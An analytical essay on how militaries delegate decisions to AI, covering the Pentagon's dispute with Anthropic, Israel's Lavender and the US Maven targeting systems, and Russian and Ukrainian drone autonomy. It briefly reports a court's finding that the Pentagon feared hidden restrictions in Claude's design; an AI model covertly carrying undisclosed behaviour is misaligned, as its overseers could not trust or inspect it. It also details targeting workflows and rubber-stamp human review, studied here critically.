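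Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, start from the problem of overload. More information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They argue that mission command works best when a great deal of detail flows up from the field and short, clear guidance flows down. Their model has two steps:

1. *Condensation* turns raw video, reports and signals into organised databases that record, for instance, how units, roads and supplies are connected.
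2. *Distillation* searches those databases for what a particular commander needs and gives him a summary, a warning or a ranked list of options.

In one example, a battalion commander who might have received 40 reports about collapsed bridges gets a single message that his main supply route is compromised, with a recommendation for another within four hours. In an academic simulation at West Point, AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing from 11 minutes to 7.7.

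Whoever decides what the software filters out gains power over the battalion commander. Matei and Reed would have commanders and their staffs choose the questions the software must answer, which protects some of his freedom. But higher headquarters would see the whole battle while he saw only what the software selected. Mission command allows him to depart from a plan that no longer fits the situation, and he can't do that if the software has filtered out the evidence that the situation has changed. Matei and Reed also acknowledge the opposite danger, that senior commanders who can see everything will be tempted to closely supervise every tactical decision.

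They propose gauging commanders' trust partly by how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations. This measure could conceal such problems, because an adoption rate of 98 per cent could mean either that the software is excellent or that officers have stopped checking it.

A January 2026 RAND study by Zachary Burdette and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion, examining command alongside three other competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and cyber offence against defence. It advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, and warns that this may mean changing important parts of how American forces traditionally operate. The study recommends this as the best approach but does not predict that American generals will give up control.

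### How decentralized is American command?

The US Army has admitted to a "say-do gap" between what it says about mission command and what it does. Jensen and Kwon write that early critics of its mission command efforts after 2012 blamed bureaucratic training at home bases. Officers who spend peacetime following procedures get little practice in the initiative they are supposed to show in war.

The usual definition of mission command, "centralised planning and decentralised execution", may be part of the problem. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects to it because even Russian commanders leave execution to their subordinates. Under that definition, a headquarters could automate all its planning, send detailed instructions to every platoon and still claim to practise mission command. Jensen and Kwon use the same definition to explain mission-type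 orders, although the captain in their story has far more freedom than it implies.

Annett and Giordano expect automation to move authority upwards whatever the doctrine. As systems become more autonomous, people have most influence when they design, program and authorise those systems. The operator becomes a supervisor who has less time to think and sees only what the system has ranked and selected. Horowitz worries less about soldiers in the field than about senior leaders, who may trust a tool such as the Maven Smart System, a dashboard for high-level commanders, too much. Soldiers have training and standard procedures to restrain them, but these don't necessarily apply to senior leaders.

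These critics offer arguments and experience, but they don't measure how much American captains decide for themselves. American command could be more centralized than its doctrine prescribes and still much less centralized than the PLA's. The theory predicted that militaries practising mission command would more often buy tools that junior leaders can direct. Jensen and Kwon want such tools, but the Pentagon has also invested in dashboards for senior leaders.

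### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2024 the Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in connection with military operations, according to an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown reported in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) that the company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Press reports repeated by Sputnik linked Claude, through Maven, to target selection for operations against Iran.

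Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

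The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Trump and Hegseth also told all federal agencies, not just the Pentagon, to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the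 military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She described the government's record as "slim". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

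Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive.

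### Who decides what is lawful?

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical. Horowitz told Schneider that the company accepts that such weapons can make sense but thinks large language models, the text-trained kind of AI behind Claude, are not ready to run them. He agrees, and doubts that a weapon using one would pass the Pentagon's own review. He adds that autonomous weapons usually have to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre couldn't control them. As far as he knows, the Pentagon wasn't asking for a weapon run by a large language model, so the dispute over weapons was mostly about a possible future request. Schneider suspects that surveillance was the real obstacle.

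The Pentagon's supporters see the dispute as a question of authority. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that commanders can't be sure what they have bought if the company supplies AI that missions depend on and keeps control over lawful uses. This is also an argument from democracy, since voters elect the government but not Anthropic.

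Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in September, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. That fear is not absurd, even if Anthropic never intended to do this, because an outsider can't easily inspect a large model for a hidden restriction.

These reasons make a better case for changing suppliers than for punishing one, because banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic does not make a military system more dependable. Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law.

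The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful uses" also offers limited reassurance, because American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons and the government's own lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, whether a particular use is legal. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to trust their judgment. Horowitz argues that if a company doubts the Pentagon will obey the law, that is a reason not to work for it at all, not a reason to object specifically to autonomous weapons.

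### Companies as agents

Feaver's theory concerns governments and soldiers, but a government that buys AI also delegates to the company that builds it. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state wants suppliers that are both highly skilled and obedient, but can't maximise both. Skilled companies know more than the officials who supervise them. They may shirk, by making too little effort, or "slip", by developing or using technology in ways the state dislikes. But strict control makes their expertise less useful or drives it away.

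Johansen and Kruck expect the balance to depend on the pace of technological change and the strength of competition with other powers. They test this against American work on autonomous weapons since the 1990s.

| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Expected form of control | American period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | State and companies pool their resources | 1990s |
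| Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines with little enforcement | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own expertise | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Binding rules, monitoring and sanctions | Early 2020s |

Johansen and Kruck find that each arrangement caused enough dissatisfaction to lead to the next. In the third period, for example, the Pentagon tried to build up its own AI expertise but struggled to compete with private employers for talent. The periods are less tidy than the table suggests. Johansen and Kruck discuss Directive 3000.09 under the third, although its first version appeared in 2012.

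The Anthropic dispute resembles the last row because it involved a mandatory contract term and a severe penalty for refusing it. It also shows a drawback of that approach, since the Pentagon gave up a model it was already using. But Hegseth used strict control to remove a company's limits on military AI, so a state that controls its suppliers more tightly does not necessarily delegate less to machines.

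The dispute also weakens the inference that rulers who keep the builders of their AI under close political control are insecure. The theory of coup-proofing expects insecure rulers to do this, but an elected American government demanded the same control over a supplier without any apparent fear of a coup. Any government that depends on software it can't fully inspect has some reason to worry about the people who make it. The American case was distinctive because the supplier could publicly refuse, sue the government and win one of its two cases.

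### Did democracy slow delegation?

The courts partly restrained the government's treatment of Anthropic. Lin's ruling concerned retaliation, and the D.C. Circuit's concerned the power to exclude a supplier. Neither decided how much a weapon may do without a human. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another developer's software.

The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed delegation more directly. On 10 June it finished a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's main principles into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also require the system to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and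 near misses. The bill would forbid AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid it to help choose nuclear targets.

The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft doesn't amount to resistance to military AI. The Republican majority accepted language that came mainly from senior Democrats, which suggests that both parties wanted clearer rules more than they wanted fewer weapons. The draft isn't binding until it becomes law.

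Congress has not always favoured caution. Johansen and Kruck describe the Navy's UCLASS project, which began as a plan for a semi-autonomous combat drone. When the Navy reduced the drone's strike role and kept changing the requirements, members of Congress were among the critics. The project eventually produced a refuelling drone. In this case, a democracy slowed the automation of combat because it could not decide what to buy, rather than because it had decided on principle to keep humans in control.

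It is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal affected weapons, since the Pentagon apparently had no plan to put Claude in them. One company's refusal can delay a project only if its rivals also refuse or lack an equally good product. The press was more effective as one of Feaver's fire alarms. Journalists reported the disputed contract terms, the revised targeting doctrine and the memo on the new command, all of which officials might have preferred to discuss in private.

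Checks inside the Pentagon look weaker. The Senate draft would have the department's operational testing office ensure that autonomous systems work reliably against an adapting enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The senior review required by the directive may have delayed or stopped some weapons, but the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

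So far, American democracy seems to have done more to publicise the argument than to slow delegation. Trump's order to speed up adoption and the plans for an autonomous warfare command both came while the lawsuits were under way. Publicity could still slow delegation later. If the Senate's provisions become law, the Pentagon's records of targeting decisions and near misses would give Congress better evidence of what the military's machines are allowed to do.

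## AI-assisted targeting in Israel and the United States

In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, two democracies used software to find targets faster than their staffs could have alone. Talmadge counts both armies among those closest to the decentralized ideal in conventional war. If they gave their software very different amounts of influence, neither regime type nor a tradition of mission command can explain the difference. Arguments about how the software selected targets now rest largely on what anonymous officers tell journalists, and records of the process would help settle them.

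The software in both wars was decision support, and both militaries say that a human approves every strike.

### How Lavender scores people

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three systems that the Israeli military uses to help plan attacks. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy? reportedly alerts operators when a marked person's phone reaches a particular place, often the family home.

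The best description of Lavender's method comes from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The presentation covered a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Its developers give it surveillance data on people the military already suspects and on a much larger population that nobody has classified. The algorithm looks for characteristics the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the suspects. Officers set the score above which a person can become a target.

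A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, suggests that sharing a chat group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, might raise a person's score. Civilians fleeing a war also change phones and addresses often. Because the unclassified population includes both civilians and undiscovered militants, nobody can tell how often the tool is wrong without investigating a sample of the people it marks.

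### Two accounts of the checking

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its account in a statement to *The Guardian*. The contrary account comes mainly from six unnamed intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024).

| Question | The military, on the record | Officers, anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A database that cross-references intelligence sources | A system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 |
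| What happens before a marked person becomes a target? | An analyst examines the case independently | For junior militants, someone checks that the person is male |
| How much civilian harm is acceptable? | Commanders weigh each strike individually | Up to 15 or 20 deaths for each junior militant, a limit set in advance |

Four of the officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the evidence behind each name. One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

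At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though not everyone on it was attacked. The true number may have been higher, since B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. He said the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, which checking the person's sex could not catch.

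The IDF denies using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets at scale, so the dispute is over what its analysts did with those targets.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation, helps explain how the two accounts could differ. It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. At least eight officers said that checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied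 that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The military and the officers may both be right if some units did not follow the policy.

The evidence on civilian harm is firmer. Kingsley reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars, the limit had rarely reached ten. The newspaper verified the military orders it described with officers who knew their content. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but insisted that they remained lawful. Officers could in principle have weighed each strike individually below the new limit, as the IDF says its commanders do, but the software gave them poor information for that judgment. Staff often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use across the surrounding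 neighbourhood, and hours could pass between the estimate and the strike.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

### Maven: from labelling video to ordering strikes

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the project grew. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System now displays its results on a shared map. By 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

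In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects an object the software has detected. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, time and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, can also answer questions and suggest courses of action. Maven has moved from helping people see what is in a video to helping them decide what to attack and how.

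CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff had previously moved targets by hand between eight or nine systems. Those transfers were slow, but each gave another person a chance to notice a mistake.

### What is established about Iran

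Stanley also gave the clearest official statement about Maven's role in the war. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, he said that the American campaign "leveraged" the system in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon would not give the outlet specific examples. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a public video reported by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the AI tools his staff were using.

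These statements establish that Maven contributed to a very large campaign, but not how many targets it proposed or how often anyone rejected one. The more detailed claims come from anonymous sources. According to Hvylya, *The Washington Post*'s sources said that Maven, running Claude, suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. The school had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International and cited by Air Force Times show a wall between it and the base by 2016.

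EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

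Three anonymous sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had skipped the targeting platform's built-in warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Semafor ran a story headlined *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike, sources say*.

These accounts are more compatible than the headline makes them seem. People left a false label in the records, software turned it into a recommendation, and people approved the recommendation without the checks that could have exposed the error. This explanation is provisional because the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

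Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second program might catch an outdated label if it uses newer data than the first.

### How human approval can hide delegation

B. had the authority to reject a name but, at 20 seconds a target, had neither the time nor the instructions to find a reason. Semafor points out that in the Minab case, reviewers who saw only the outdated records would have had little cause for doubt. They would have needed to compare old satellite images with new ones. Even with good information, officers may defer to a machine out of automation bias.

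The number of approvals therefore reveals little about who is deciding. A better measure is how many wrong recommendations people catch:

*wrong targets approved = names on the list × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss*

If a list of 37,000 names has a 10 per cent error rate, reviewers who miss every error approve 3,700 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch four errors in five approve 740. Both groups put a human in the loop, but reviewers who miss every error contribute little to the decision. A military could measure how well its officers catch errors by adding known false targets to the list in exercises and counting how many they reject.

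Approval can also come before the software produces any names. When the Israeli army accepted Lavender's results after testing a sample, it approved the whole method, and later approvals added little human judgment. Lowering the threshold for inclusion was a similar decision, since it could add thousands of people to the list without anyone considering them individually.

Poor records make this kind of delegation hard to detect afterwards. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked Central Command about a deadly American strike in 2024. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used in the targeting. The command later said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted.

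### Comparisons within and across regimes

The Italian study that compares Maven with Israel's systems concludes that AI amplifies existing pressures, including the intensity of the conflict, the culture of the institution and the perceived threat, but does not by itself erode democratic control of war. The study's contrast between careful American procedure and Israeli haste looks weaker if Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are right about Minab. Some contrast remains, because officers say the Israeli army told staff to accept Lavender's recommendations wholesale, and nobody has reported that American commanders did the same with Maven.

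Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare Lavender with five civilian or police systems. Two are from autocracies: China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines surveillance data on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro. The other three are American licence plate cameras, British facial recognition vans and a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud. The researchers traced each system from conception to current use and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices. They expected large differences between regimes but found no clear division between democracies and autocracies.

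One shared feature was "symbolic safeguards", checks that exist formally but constrain little. The main example is the 20-second review of Lavender's targets. Another is an American rule that police must record why they search licence plate data, which officers often satisfy with vague entries. In Moscow, the problem was that the authorities introduced Sfera for paying fares and then used it to detain protesters.

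The study is stronger evidence that democracies can build such systems than that regime type makes no difference. Sania and colleagues chose only six cases, all with enough public information in English, and looked for harmful features before considering what might offset them. Their account of Lavender's checks also relies on +972 Magazine, so it doesn't independently confirm the magazine's reporting. Their findings include some differences that favour democracies. Outside evaluators tested only the Dutch and British systems, and only Amsterdam formally scrapped its system, after audits found bias. Information on oversight was scarcest for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems, which suggests that military secrecy can make a democracy's software almost as hard to examine as an autocracy's.

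### Urgency, casualties, law and command

Urgency best explains the change in Israel. The country was a democracy with much the same army before and after 7 October 2023, but its targeting practices changed within hours. Its leaders believed they faced an existential threat. The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, according to 11 officers and officials. Five officers said many staff were then encouraged to propose a set number of new targets each day. The demand for more targets came first, and software made it possible to meet that demand. But urgency alone doesn't determine how carefully people check targets, because some Israeli units kept stricter standards than others in the same war.

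Tolerance of civilian casualties mattered too. +972 Magazine's sources describe a vengeful mood after the Hamas attack, though this is evidence about soldiers, not the wider public. For comparison, the magazine cites General Peter Gersten, an American deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, who said on the record that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. That war did not begin with a mass attack on American soil, so the difference may reflect circumstances as much as national attitudes.

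Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect democracies to correct biased systems because people harmed by those systems can complain. Gazans can't vote in Israeli elections and Iranians can't vote in American ones, so this mechanism is weaker in war. But in November 2023, Israel halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in some strikes. +972 Magazine's sources say that the mass targeting of junior militants ended partly because of American pressure and partly to save bombs.

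Both countries have military lawyers, so having legal review cannot explain much of the difference between them. What the lawyers review may matter more. Kingsley notes that the laws of war leave officers wide discretion over what counts as excessive harm. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" to such a high level of civilian harm. A lawyer who approves a general limit on civilian deaths restrains individual strikes less than one who asks whether a particular target is worth the expected deaths.

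Israel's command culture gave both its officers and its software more influence. Mid-ranking officers needed senior approval only for certain targets, such as those near schools or hospitals. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The high command still decided which kinds of people officers could attack and how many civilians they could endanger. Within those limits, mission command let junior officers use the software quickly and let some of them do very little to check its results.

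## Russia and Ukraine: drone autonomy under wartime pressure

Russia, a personal autocracy with a centralized army, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine is an imperfect democracy whose front-line units often choose and modify their own equipment. Both armies fly cheap drones built from similar commercial electronics, and each jams the other's radio links. If regime type or command style strongly affects what a military hands over to machines, the two sides' drones should differ in how much they decide without a human.

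### A faster chain of command, still run from the top

In the early 2000s Russian headquarters could not pass orders digitally and worked on paper. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) describes how reforms that began in late 2008 cut the stages an order passed through from sixteen to five and gave regional commanders control of most forces in their areas. In December 2014 Russia opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow to connect political leaders, the General Staff and the regional commands in real time. The centre was likely to have full links to lower headquarters by 2027.

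As with skip-echelon command in the PLA, faster orders do not give subordinates more freedom. McDermott and Bartles call the Russian system "top heavy" and quote General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, as saying that Vladimir Putin set the objectives in Syria and followed the fighting in every sector. According to a Russian military dictionary, combat orders must exclude "the possibility of different interpretations", which leaves less room for judgment than a mission-type order does. McDermott and Bartles think Russian field commanders have more personal influence over plans than Western ones and work with fairly small staffs. Their subordinates have far less influence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Tracing Russia's Path to Network-Centric Military Capability*, written before the invasion, lists among Russia's lasting problems a lack of delegated authority down the chain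 of command and of individual initiative at the tactical level.

Automating this command system was difficult, and after a large exercise in 2012 the General Staff recommended cancelling the contract. Political support saved the project, and the system performed much better in a 2016 exercise. But the reformers had concentrated on headquarters, as Soviet planners did in the 1960s, and the war depended heavily on small drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes an army that began the invasion without a steady supply of drones or organised training for their operators. Officers who saw the need had to act without official support and sometimes against resistance. Some contract soldiers still reach the front after three weeks' training, which does little to prepare them to act on their own initiative.

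### Volunteers in a centralized army

Civilians filled much of the gap. Project Archangel, which a Russian entrepreneur founded in 2022, grew from a small group of engineers into a network of drone schools in about 20 cities. Working in garages, other volunteers designed the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. After it worked well at the front, the government paid for mass production. Defence minister Andrei Belousov said he was fully satisfied with this decentralized, "garage-level" development.

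Some fighting units also had unusual freedom, but the state later absorbed several of them. In August 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre, partly out of elite volunteer formations such as "Judgement Day". Its operators travel along the front, fighting, setting up local drone schools and spreading new tactics. Rubicon then became the leading formation of a new Unmanned Systems Forces branch, which centralizes command of drone units.

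CSIS presents this as a way to spread methods that worked. Another possible motive is fear of independent armed groups, since the private Wagner force had mutinied and marched towards Moscow in June 2023. Either way, the freedom Russia allowed covered designs, training and tactics, but not changes to a superior's plan.

### How Ukrainian units get their drones

Ukrainian units rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, their modular design lets units adapt them quickly for different missions. Units also order equipment themselves. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that one front-line unit ordered the first batch of TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, after a demonstration, despite early scepticism.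 The Khartiia brigade flies Bumblebee drones from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. LB.ua (2026) reports that these drones can recognise a target from a stored library, lock on to it and strike, with or without a pilot.

The central government controls access to large orders. A new model first needs "codification", an official approval that allows large-scale state purchases (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*). The process can be quick. DroneXL (2026) reports that The Fourth Law and another company began work on a 40-kilometre drone in the spring and that the armed forces could order it by July.

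Ukraine's defence ministry also prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, although the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons as a whole. Ukrainian brigades have considerable freedom over equipment, but this alone doesn't show whether a battalion commander may abandon a bad plan.

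### What jamming does to a drone

An FPV pilot needs a video signal from the drone and a control signal to it. A jammer can drown out either one. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, so the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most. Unlike an air defence crew, an FPV pilot may have time to decide but no way to send the decision to the drone.

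A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it adds weight and reduces the drone's range and payload. The alternative is to let onboard software finish the attack. Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, so some drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes a recent Russian example. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched terrain images in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) points out.

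Jamming is therefore a very good reason to automate navigation and the final approach, but a weaker reason to let software choose the target. If the target is a building, a person can pick it before launch and load its picture onto the drone. Software has to choose only when the target may have moved, or when its exact location is unknown and the link may fail before a pilot can find it.

### A Ukrainian and a Russian drone, step by step

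The TFL-1 module and the Molniya drone are useful to compare because both are cheap and mass-produced. With TFL-1, a pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target. The module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres and keeps following the target if the link fails. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists three modes: manual tracking, AI targeting and a neural-network mode tuned for armoured vehicles. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Russia and Ukraine have so far used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator has chosen a target, although the term "AI targeting" may suggest that the software chooses it.

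The standard Molniya works much the same way. The operator locks on to a target, and the software follows a moving, high-contrast object without identifying whether it is a tank or a bus.

In 2026 Russia began using a different version over the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July one of these drones killed three civilians near a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators say the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. They were programmed to fly to the station, where the software was to find a target on its own. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the software was trained to recognise propane tanks, but that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

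| Step | Ukrainian FPV drone with TFL-1 | Standard Molniya | Molniya without antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | Human | Human | Human |
| Flying there | Human | Human | Software, using stored images |
| Picking the object to hit | Human | Human | Software, from types it has learned |
| Final approach | Software | Software | Software |
| Calling off the attack | Human, while the link lasts | Human, while the link lasts | Nobody |

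The last row shows the largest difference. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 450 metres in about 16 seconds, so a pilot who loses the link at that distance cannot call off the attack during those 16 seconds. A drone without an antenna that flies 40 kilometres at the same speed cannot be recalled for 24 minutes, during which a bus could pull into the petrol station.

The evidence about Zaporizhzhia comes mainly from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Even so, a drone without an antenna can't receive a pilot's instructions. The code is better evidence that the software made the final choice, because Ukrainian experts say it listed the types of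 target the drone would attack.

### Numbers and hit rates

DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary figures from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with the TFL-1 module. The module cost about $70 and added 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. At those hit rates, a unit uses an average of 1.25 drones per hit instead of five. Even with the higher price, each hit costs at most as much as 1.5 of the old drones. Almost any army would want that saving, whatever its country's political system.

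A single brigade may not be typical, and its pilots may have improved or chosen easier targets. The maker claims a broader range, from two to five times as many successful missions. RBC-Ukraine describes early tests in which the first ten launches all hit. This is encouraging, but the true hit rate could be lower, since a system that hits 80 per cent of the time would still have about a one in ten chance of hitting ten times in a row.

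By July 2026, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. In autumn 2025, the company's founder had expected most front-line drones to have similar guidance within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The production figure isn't enough to tell whether he was right, because it doesn't include the total number of drones or other companies' modules.

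CSIS gives launch numbers for Russian drones but no hit rates. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets, an older and more sophisticated type. A basic Molniya cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. All the mass-produced Molniya versions include simple homing software. CSIS gives no comparable count for the version without an antenna, although *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported its mass use three days before the fatal attack.

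### Fast adoption, limited delegation

Both armies spread AI through their drone fleets within about two years, but mostly delegated only the last seconds of an attack to it. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that pilots in Ukraine still flew their drones by hand until the final stretch. Valle also doubted that full autonomy was militarily desirable. An army can therefore install AI in tens of thousands of drones without giving any of them authority to choose a target.

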